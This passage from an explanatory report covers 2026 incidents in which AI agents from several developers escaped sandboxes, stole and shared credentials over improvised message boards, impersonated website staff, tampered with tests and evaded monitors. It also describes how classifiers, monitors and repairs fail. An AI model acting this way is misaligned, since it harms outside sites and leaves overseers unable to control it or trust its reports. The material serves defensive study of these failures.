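The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17 percent "the honest number", but it rests on only 52 cases, so each case changes it by nearly two percentage points. Anthropic collected those cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

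In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by revising the instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

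In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that, without auto mode, users reviewing permission requests would realistically be tired rather than careful. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, although they reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes.

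A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for Anthropic and, partway through each coding session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers also became less attentive during a session, stopping about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

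The gap is too large to dismiss, but the study may understate how well people protect systems they care about, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a company's engineers would. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could explain some of this.

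Anthropic also hired outside testers from Apollo Research, who attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic cautions that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary work.

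Auto mode has also stopped agents at Anthropic. One tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Another tried to end processes on about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had lined up deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

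### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can classify nearly every session correctly even though most of its alerts are false, because real overreach is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents overstep in 10 of 10,000 sessions. A monitor that catches 80 percent of overreaches and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless sessions would produce about 8 correct alerts and 100 false ones.

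The monitor catches 8 of the 10 real cases. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,990 sessions, or about 100. The reviewers therefore receive about 108 alerts, of which roughly 1 in 13 is real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, they spend about 27 hours finding 8 cases.

Catching more overreaches barely changes the proportion of alerts that are real. If the monitor caught all 10, that proportion would be about 9 percent. If the company instead cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent and still caught 8, there would be about 10 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be real. In practice, a developer usually has to miss some overreaches to get fewer false alarms, as Anthropic did with its second stage.

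A reviewer who has dismissed a dozen false alerts in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, and it may be real. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly protects against this, because staff have to show that an alert is false before they let the work continue. But if the alerts that page staff were as unreliable as those in the example, the rule would stop a lot of harmless research. The rule is practical only if OpenAI reserves paging for serious alerts, as it says it does.

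A user who runs 100 sessions can expect about one alert, which will almost certainly be false. If each alert pauses the session until the user agrees to continue, the user soon learns to agree, which is the habit that automated approval was supposed to replace.

False blocks are more likely in long sessions when the monitor judges every action separately. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent per action, a session with 200 checked actions would have a better than even chance of at least one false block, if the errors were independent. Both companies limit the disruption by letting the agent try something else after a rejection. In Anthropic's system, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, and Claude Code prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, one of its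 customers, include a block. It presents this as evidence that auto mode is doing useful work, but that can't be determined without knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

### Catching attempts or preventing them

OpenAI uses the case of the long-horizon model to argue for iterative deployment, which means giving a model to a limited number of people, watching what goes wrong and correcting it before more people get access. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never fully match real use. Monitoring a limited release lets staff discover a failure while they can still pause the model, and they can then turn that failure into a new test. The case partly supports this argument, because the trial exposed behaviour that the existing tests had missed, but only after the model had posted its work in public.

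Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for pausing the model and for what he calls "one hell of a candid report". But he argues that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts and do little to remove its motive, so OpenAI put a badly misaligned model back to work under tighter security. A company that caught an employee repeatedly working around its security would dismiss the employee. In his view, a developer who only patches the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb", but iterative deployment can work if the developer uses each warning to find the underlying problem.

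He also asks why the earlier safeguards detected these incidents only afterwards, and how the new ones would catch behaviour nobody has anticipated. He points out that the model revealed its escape by posting its results. An agent that left its sandbox for another reason might not have revealed its escape.

Mowshowitz doubts that forgetfulness was the real problem, and the two incidents partly support him. The model that got a credential past the scanner wrote that it was circumventing the scanner, so it had not lost track of the restriction. But the fading reminders in Anthropic's Mythos 5 experiment suggest that long runs do weaken instructions. Training a model to retain its instructions therefore addresses more than one incident, though it won't help when a model retains a rule but breaks it to complete the task.

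OpenAI has since gone further with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company monitors Astra's full trajectories whenever the model uses tools internally, and has added a similar monitor for customers' use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is closer to what Mowshowitz wanted, because it suggests that the model attempts such behaviour less often.

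However, the number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor can detect. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When researchers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Astra was also better at staying within its authorised scope in OpenAI's other tests, so the improvement is probably real, but part of the drop in flags may come from behaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

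## Why does fixing each hole after the fact fall short?

When developers build a guardrail from an incident record, they are responding to something an agent has already done, and until the guardrail is in place, the same agent or others like it can do it again. The record also draws attention to the route the agent took, which may matter less than why it was looking for one. Nearly everyone agrees that developers should fix known holes, but people disagree about how much protection these repairs give when agents are numerous, persistent and getting better at finding flaws.

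### Warnings that staff saw but did not understand

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the package server on 26 May, but the alert that led staff to stop them came 54 days later, on 19 July. An earlier alert, on 27 June, had led staff to the agents' message board 14 days before agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. More sensors alone would not have eliminated these delays, because people at OpenAI had seen some of the activity in both cases.

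They had not understood what it meant. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require people from several teams. OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have".

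Responding earlier might not have been enough. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, then resumed testing two days later with the same research model and test. If staff had stopped the run on 27 June without understanding the message board, they would probably have restarted it in much the same way. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a rule would have covered the June alert, but not behaviour that nobody has thought to list.

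Other developers were slow too. Anthropic's July review found break-ins dating back about three months, to April. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing* reports that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords and using others it found online. Google learned of this in late July from Irregular, which ran the test. According to Google, the model stopped by itself in all three cases, so the delay may have done little harm, but that was luck and not a result of the response.

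When agents act on outside systems, tracing the activity to them can take longer still, and a developer can't learn much from an incident until someone has traced it to its agents. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes apparently failed attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The research lab Transluce reported them to the Canadian government on 28 September, 123 days after the first attempt. Transluce thought the attempts resembled the activity of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute them.

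Delay also matters within a single run. In October, Anthropic reviewed how Claude Mythos 5 had tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code during the British test. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", according to the Associated Press, even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. Someone who notices an attack late may have to end the run, because correcting the agent may not work.

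### Safeguards that were running elsewhere

A developer can have an effective safeguard and still suffer the incident it was meant to prevent, if the safeguard is not running in the right place. A model's attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the software and instructions of OpenAI's products. OpenAI also says its current monitor, which reads agents' chains of thought, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Neither safeguard was in use during the test. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations.

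Both claims come from tests that OpenAI ran on its own systems after the event. OpenAI's wording, "can fall", doesn't make clear whether a 100-fold drop is the typical result or the best one. OpenAI also doesn't give the starting rate, so outsiders can't work out how many agents would still have attacked.

Hindsight also weakens the claim about the monitor. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitoring for the types of behaviour seen in the incident, so the current version may do better on this case than an earlier one would have. Even a page a day ahead might not have protected everyone, because agents had taken over the CyberGym application on Modal nearly two days before they breached Hugging Face. Somebody would also have had to act on the page, and nobody acted on the June alert.

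Even so, the tests suggest that OpenAI already had useful protections and mainly needed to extend them. It has begun to do so by requiring chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

A threshold like this leaves out weaker models, which can also cause trouble outside the company. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Associated Press reports that the tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October.

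### A new message board within three days

OpenAI's rebuilt package server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, with the June vulnerability blocked and the agents' message board gone. Less than 47 hours later, an agent had reached the internet through the server. Agents had a new message board about 63 hours after the server came online. They needed less time than that, since OpenAI did not resume its cybersecurity tests until 7 July.

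The repairs didn't remove the agents' reasons for looking for holes. Some tasks still had no permitted solution, and the research model may have kept a habit, learned in training, of leaving notes. The sandboxes could also still connect to a server that had internet access. OpenAI had removed the shared credential that agents used to write on the first board, but the agents built the second one without logging in.

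After 20 July, OpenAI changed more of these conditions by removing the package server from this research environment, initially blocking all outgoing connections from the sandboxes, and no longer using the research model. These measures don't depend on knowing which flaw an agent will find next, but they interrupt far more legitimate research than a software update does.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reports that OpenAI's agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits over three months to DseWiki, a small German site for programmers, and resisted the moderator's efforts to remove them. The agents were using the wiki to trade answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The moderator could delete posts but could not change the test or the agents. After Reuters broke the story on 4 September,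 volunteers kept finding other sites where agents had gathered, so blocking DseWiki alone would not have ended the practice.

OpenAI says it is making wider use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the agents' reason for looking for hacks, but OpenAI has not yet published evidence of how well it works. Mowshowitz argues that people have become numb to misaligned models and respond only when the misalignment gets in the way of a planned release, which is too harsh a description of OpenAI's current plans, at least on paper.

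### Gemini agents and Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, the AI safety company Trajectory Labs tested whether agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would take unauthorised actions when a task was impossible, even with the protections built into Google's service. The agents had to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The agents met one block after another, and Trajectory Labs repeatedly told them never to stop or give up.

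Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff, and says that they accessed no private data. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* draws on Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs to describe the order of events. It adds that Trajectory Labs identified Gemini, and that Epoch AI has not independently verified which models took part.

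On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private test records. Epoch AI noticed and opened a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. Within three hours Epoch AI had received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered this when it read the transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organizations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site.

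On 23 October some agents worked out that they were using a copy of the site and reached the real one anyway. When the testers blocked that route, an agent found another. After the testers barred direct connections, an agent obtained the site's public pages indirectly. A later analysis found that the agents had also turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, as OpenAI's agents had done. One agent used a technique that another had posted to get credentials and finish the task on a copy of the site that the testers had deliberately made vulnerable.

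From 26 October, Epoch AI took part in further tests knowing the agents would have internet access, and its site received more than 65,000 requests. Trajectory Labs also ran tests in environments with no network. The agents there tried to switch off a mock control that appeared to be blocking their connection, and succeeded in all three complete runs. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, the company suspended all its tests on 2 November.

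The agents were ordered never to give up, so these tests are a poor guide to how often Gemini agents would do this in ordinary work. They are better evidence of the limits of the blocks, each of which closed one route but left the agents with an unreachable goal and an order to pursue it. Trajectory Labs kept both on purpose because it wanted to study them. A developer who had set an impossible task by accident could have corrected it after the first day.

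Epoch AI's access controls also seem to have worked, because the agents reached no private data. Restricting who could read the data was more effective than trying to close every path to the website. Trajectory Labs acknowledges that it should have had Epoch AI's permission and more safeguards from the start. It now recommends strictly isolated environments for such tests, even those not about cybersecurity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

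### One discovery among a thousand agents

A repair that makes a flaw harder to find may do little if enough agents are looking. Suppose each of *n* agents has a chance *p* of finding a way out of its sandbox, and the agents search independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 agents each have a 0.1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 63 percent. A repair that halves each agent's chance to 0.05 percent only lowers this to 39 percent. If the developer then ran ten such tests, the chance of at least one escape would be more than 99 percent.

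A much stronger guardrail helps more, but the number of agents still matters. If OpenAI's 100-fold reduction applied here, the chance would be about 1 percent with 1,000 agents and about 26 percent with 30,000. These probabilities are invented, but OpenAI did restart ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents.

Real agents are not independent. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so 1,000 of them are likely to try fewer different routes than 1,000 unrelated searchers would. If they all behaved identically, the chance that any escaped would be 0.1 percent, the same as for one agent. The true figure lies between that and the figure for independent agents, and different tasks and random variation raise it.

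Sharing discoveries can let many more agents escape. If the 1,000 agents don't share what they find, on average one of them gets out. If the first to succeed can tell all the others how, then all 1,000 can get out in 63 percent of tests, and the average rises to 632, even if the agents are no better at hacking.

In OpenAI's test, one agent found Hugging Face credentials, and the message board made them available to all the others. Sharing can also continue after a run has ended, as it did on 19 July, when agents used leftover material to regain administrator access. Fixing the original flaw would not have been enough, because staff also had to find everything the agents had stored and replace the stolen keys.

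### Damage that a repair cannot reverse

A guardrail added after an incident can only prevent later incidents. OpenAI quickly closed the public pull request that its long-horizon model had opened, but people had already read it. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but agents had put some private data in public repositories, where others may have copied it.

So far the victims have mostly been lucky. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that the attack on Hugging Face did no major damage to the company's systems or customers. But it argues that a more critical target with weaker security could have suffered far more, and that nobody knows what a similar swarm of AI agents would do to a bank, a hospital or a government agency. It adds that developers have since trained far more capable systems.

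Learning from incidents works well when the early ones do little harm and resemble the later, more harmful ones. There is some reason to hope for this, since developers got many warnings from the 2026 cases before anyone suffered serious harm. But some of those cases were mild by chance. Beginning on 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted piece of software in OpenAI's package store with its own version, to try to get its target to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the replacement, but the target would have run it if OpenAI's systems had created or restarted the target at the right time.

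### Tests built from the last incident

An agent may pass an evaluation based on a past incident without having learned the general rule. Suppose the developer of the sales agent trains it not to read the open backup, then offers it the same backup in 100 tests. If the agent leaves the backup alone every time, it may have learned to respect the locked folder or only to avoid backups. To find out, the developer has to put the figures somewhere new, such as a colleague's mailbox.

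OpenAI based its claim about its monitor on a test using an incident it had already studied closely, so the result is limited evidence that the monitor would catch unfamiliar ones. For a more informative test, engineers could adjust the monitor without using some of the cases, perhaps the German wiki or the Medicare portal, and then check whether it catches them. Anthropic did something like this when it tested its improved auto mode classifier on unfamiliar attacks.

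A reconstruction of a past incident can also miss what makes a model dangerous, as Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack did with Mythos 5. OpenAI accepts that "future incidents may not resemble this one" and says it is prioritising techniques that work against unfamiliar behaviour. Tests based on past incidents are still useful as a minimum standard, because a model that fails one is repeating a mistake its developer knows about.

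### "Penetrate and patch"

Computer security specialists had a version of this argument decades before AI agents existed. Critics use "penetrate and patch" to describe trying to break into a finished system, repairing whatever flaws turn up, and then treating the system as secure. They object that a failed break-in proves only that those testers did not get in during the time they had. An attacker needs only one route that the defender missed, and a hurried repair can introduce a new flaw. The critics would rather designers build systems so that whole types of attack can't succeed.

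OpenAI's package server fits this criticism, since agents found new flaws in it soon after staff repaired the June one. OpenAI also says it has patched the "vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed, though some still slip through as tasks become more complex and models more capable. That is encouraging, but it can't account for any hacks nobody has noticed.

Agents make it harder to keep fixing holes one at a time. Human testers are expensive and stop when their contract ends, whereas agents may search for flaws during any task they can't finish. The security company Sophos recommends blocking the techniques that many attacks share instead of trying to patch each flaw quickly, because a zero-day then triggers the same control as a known vulnerability. Sophos sells security products, but its advice to leave fewer paths between sensitive systems and the internet would have applied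 directly to OpenAI's package server.

This criticism can be taken too far, because an organisation still has to deal with known flaws however well it designs its systems. On 19 July, for example, agents took control of the machine that hosted part of OpenAI's package server by adapting a published attack on a publicly known flaw in the machine's operating system.

### What repairs achieve

The best argument for reacting to incidents is that some dangers are very hard to foresee. Before agents began leaving each other notes on a package server, a designer could have spent months listing forbidden communication channels without including the names of the server's folders. OpenAI learned more about where to look from the notes than it could have from any test written beforehand. When it searched old training runs for similar behaviour, it found that other agents had been improvising channels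 too.

Repairs also make the next attack harder. After the July rebuild, agents tried again to become administrators of the package server and failed at first. They succeeded on 13 July, six days after testing resumed, and needed a different vulnerability to do it. The added difficulty did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents could reach the internet without being administrators. If a monitor had alerted staff and a rule had required them to stop the test, those six days might have been enough to protect the company.

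A fast reaction can be effective. AISI contained the incident in its own test within about an hour of discovering it, and PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package about as quickly, although some outside computers had already installed it.

Repairs can also add up. In the example with 1,000 agents, one repair that halved each agent's chance of escape left a 39 percent chance that at least one would get out. Five such repairs in a row would leave about 3 percent if the agents stayed the same, but they don't. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) cites researchers who said that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If each repair were followed by a new model twice as likely as the last to find a way out, the chance after five repairs would still be 63 percent.

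## Can developers close the holes before agents find them?

Some developers now use a hack agent, an AI agent that searches an environment for exploitable weaknesses before other agents work or train in it. This is still a form of "penetrate and patch", but developers can fix the weaknesses the hack agent finds before a model earns any reward for exploiting them.

### Removing leaked answers

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on two AI models of that name, describes the method. Many of the models' training tasks involved fixing bugs in open-source software. The agent received an old version of a project and a description of a bug, and it earned a reward if its fix passed the tests. But the project's own programmers had long since published a fix. In early experiments the model repeatedly looked for such fixes. When it had to fix a bug in matplotlib,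 a charting library, it wrote, "Let me directly fetch and inspect the relevant files from the latest matplotlib."

Xiaomi's team first deleted logs, leftover patches and compiled files that could reveal a solution, cut off each project's history at the point where the task begins, and blocked network access. They also told the model not to retrieve existing fixes.

The team then ran a hack agent on the cleaned environments. It tried the exploits the team already knew and looked for new ones, and found many that the clean-up had missed and that no model had used in training. The team blocked those and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

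A model may still discover shortcuts as it improves, so Xiaomi kept auditing trajectories during training. When a grader confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked answer, the attempt received zero reward. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout the final training run, but with about 25,000 attempts per training step, that could still mean nearly 500 hacks per step. The figure also excludes any hacks the grader missed. Xiaomi doesn't report what the rate would have been without the hack agent, so it is hard to tell how much the agent reduced hacking.

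If agents rarely succeed honestly, even an uncommon leak can account for much of the reward they learn from. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes an early training run in which agents had to add features to existing software. In 12.33 percent of attempts, the agents recovered the original code from copies left in the environment, and these attempts made up 42.84 percent of those that earned a reward. The tasks were hard, and in an initial screening a model had failed all eight tries on about 83 percent of them. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against tampering, but they don't report how often agents recovered the original code afterwards.

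### Shortcuts that depend on the agent

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, found that cleaning the starting environment is not enough. It distinguishes leaks already in the environment, such as tests the agent can edit, from shortcuts that depend on what the agent decides to look for. Engineers can remove the leaks they know about, but they can't list in advance everything a more capable agent will think of searching for.

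The team had already deleted the later history of each project and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. It then ran an automated review of how its model Qwen-Turbo behaved on software repair tasks during training. The model passed the tests in 60.0 percent of attempts overall.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
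| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to tests it could see | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Writing code with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

The first five behaviours use things in the environment, and attempts that included them did worse than average. The team thinks this is because the clean-up had made these behaviours less advantageous. Attempts in which the agent retrieved a solution did 12 percentage points better than average, so training would tend to encourage retrieval even though it was rare.

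These are correlations, and they may mislead in both directions. Agents may tamper with tests mainly when they can't solve a task, which would lower the success rate of tampering even if tampering helped. Tasks whose solutions are easiest to find may also be easier to solve anyway. The finding that agents kept looking for answers after the clean-up doesn't depend on the success rates.

To deal with this, the team had a monitor read each trajectory during training and penalise suspicious searches. After each stage, an AI reviewer looked for new tricks and added any it found to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57 percent without monitored training to 0.56 percent with it. The share it passed without triggering the monitor rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent.

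The improvement is large, but the monitor that penalised the model in training also determined which successes counted as clean. If the model had learned a trick that the monitor could not detect, the results would have counted it as a clean success. The regular reviews reduce this risk if the reviewer catches tricks that the monitor misses.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

A hack agent's failure to break in is better evidence of security when the agent is strong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how much the agent's strength matters, using 49 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark. An attacking model received the bug description, the tests, and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and had to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug.

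Rajan ran the patches against the tests and compared each one that passed with the correct fix, partly by running both on the same inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the correct one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4 percent) were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same tasks and tests, the average over three runs was 57.8 percent. A developer who had audited the tasks with the older model would have missed more than half of the hackable ones.

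Sonnet 5.5's higher rate came when it saw an excerpt of the correct fix, which an agent in training would not normally see. When Rajan withheld the excerpt, the rate fell to 32.0 percent. A patch can also differ from the official fix in ways that don't matter. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug description mentions, the rates are 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt. The tasks come from only two software projects.

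Repairing the tests proved harder than finding the weaknesses. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the hacks, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported that 9 of 11 tasks had been repaired, based on another model's judgement. When Rajan later ran the tests, they confirmed the repair of only one of the seven hackable tasks that the judge had reported as repaired. The original hackability rate, 28.6 percent, was also too high, because three of the supposed hacks were the correct fix.

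The third version, from November, is more encouraging about repairs. Rajan counts a repair only if the correct fix passes the new test and the wrong one fails it when both are run. He applied this standard to wrong fixes in a public set of trajectories that had been used to train a coding model, and obtained working tests for 290 of 324. One of the wrong fixes had removed two security checks from a login system and still passed the original tests.

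Even a thorough repair by people leaves holes. According to Rajan, the maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 then found a hack in 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from the repaired benchmark. An attacking agent did much worse on a benchmark of scientific tasks, where it had up to an hour per task and failed on all 61 that it finished. But when Rajan corrupted correct results for 40 of these tasks, five of the graders accepted clearly wrong answers. An attacker's failure is therefore useful evidence about a grader, but it doesn't show that the grader rejects wrong answers.

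### Anthropic's environment freeze

Anthropic tried to clean up its training environments months before it discovered that Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, dates the effort to February, when staff saw Claude Mythos Preview addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. The model was also adding many disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments.

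By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and the staff couldn't keep up. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought. It tries to avoid this because a model trained that way may learn to hide its reasoning.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system that runs the environments, and each environment's owners tested and repaired it. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its production environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

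The process missed some flaws, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic suspects that the work prevented worse incidents and that gaps in it contributed to the ones that happened. Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments supports the idea that such environments can cause serious misconduct, but it can't show how much misconduct the freeze prevented. Better environments also don't remove the behaviour entirely. Claude Mythos 5.1 still showed it in simulated exercises that had no permitted solution.

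### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed after July

Both companies published plans at the end of August, after the break-ins became public. The plans overlap a good deal but differ in who acts when something goes wrong.

| Reform | OpenAI, 26 August | Anthropic, 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Virtual machines for risky code, behind two separate layers of network controls | Stronger sandboxes for its riskiest hacking tests, with no internet by default |
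| Monitoring | Required whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests | Real-time monitoring of hacking tests and higher-risk training; later review of most other internal use |
| Response to an alert | Staff pause severe cases unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | In hacking tests, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
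| Impossible tasks | Rewards for recognising them, asking for clarification or stopping safely | Checks on environments before training; outside testers must confirm that a task can be solved |
| Attack by the company's own models | Automated attacks on research systems, which are to become continuous | Models try to escape a sandbox before tests begin in it |

On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began to stop the runs more than five and a half hours after an alert, although the rule required them to pause the runs within 30 minutes.

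But agents could continue for as long as an hour. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents needed less than half an hour to get production credentials and share them on their message board. OpenAI eventually wants the system to shut down severe cases without waiting for staff.

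In its hacking tests, Anthropic already uses a classifier that stops an attempted escape before the command runs. Because it acts before anyone can review the alarm, a false alarm also ends the task. That may be acceptable in a test that Anthropic can run again, but it would be more disruptive in the middle of an engineer's work.

Anthropic also modified the classifier for use in training, to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may only learn to avoid getting caught. Xiaomi and the Qwen team accepted this risk when they used detected cheating to adjust rewards. OpenAI is also extending its use of reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour. No developer has published a comparison showing which approach produces less hidden cheating.

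### Making it possible to stop

The companies deal with impossible tasks at different points. Anthropic wants its outside testers to confirm that a challenge can be solved before they start the test. That check would have helped when a practice target had gone offline before the test began, but it would miss a target that fails halfway through, as one did when Anthropic's internal research model was working on it.

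Developers can't check every task thoroughly either. OpenAI says that the scale of its training, combined with unstable infrastructure and small misconfigurations, makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the "updated" time read a particular value. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent searched its environment and found that it had far more control over the computer than it needed. It used that control to change the time and received a positive reward.

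This is why OpenAI also rewards models for stopping. Suppose, as before, that 63 of 64 agents report that the sales figures are missing and one copies the old draft. If the grader gives the honest reports 1 and the copy 0, the same formula that used to encourage the copy now gives it an advantage of about −7.9 and each honest report about +0.13. But the grader must have a way to identify broken tasks. If it rewarded every claim that a task was impossible, an agent could earn full reward by giving up on hard tasks. Anthropic had weak evidence of a similar problem when it removed broken tasks from the training of Mythos 5.

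Writing clear instructions takes less work than closing every hole. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if someone connects the sandbox by mistake. A claim about access can be false, as it was in the tests that Irregular built, and an agent that discovers this has still not been told to stay offline. Testers must also list the permitted targets and actions. They still need a sealed sandbox, since an agent can ignore instructions and their effect fades over a long run.

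### Fewer permissions and independent layers

The agent that changed the time on its post could do so because its browser ran with full administrator rights. Under least privilege, the browser would have had only the rights it needed to open web pages. The principle also limits how long access lasts. An agent filling in the sales report might get permission to read one spreadsheet for an hour, so a credential stolen from it the next day would be useless.

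Many accounts have *standing access*, meaning they keep their permissions even when they aren't using them. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to customer data or model weights. OpenAI has also cut standing privileges and removed vulnerable services that different parts of its research environment shared.

Least privilege limits what an agent can do with one successful attack. *Defence in depth* adds further barriers that still work after the first has failed. Suppose each of two barriers fails in 1 of 100 attacks. If the failures are independent, both will fail together in 1 of 10,000. If the same weakness opens both, they may fail together in 1 of 100, and the second barrier adds nothing. This difference explains why OpenAI now puts one set of network controls around the sandbox and a separate set around the wider cluster.

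In July the network controls around the sandboxes held, but agents got around them through the package server. OpenAI says it is now isolating, restricting or replacing such services, and that workloads will not be able to change their own network boundaries.

Anthropic acknowledges that its tests had relied largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the environment. When the environment was misconfigured, nothing else kept Claude off the internet. Anthropic now also requires explicit limits in the prompt, a check that the sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can end a run.

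OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which can be decoys such as a credential that no legitimate task requires. Checking whether an agent has used the decoy can therefore be more reliable than judging whether its behaviour looks suspicious. An agent that recognises a decoy can avoid it, so decoys work best alongside other controls.

### Letting a model attack its own sandbox

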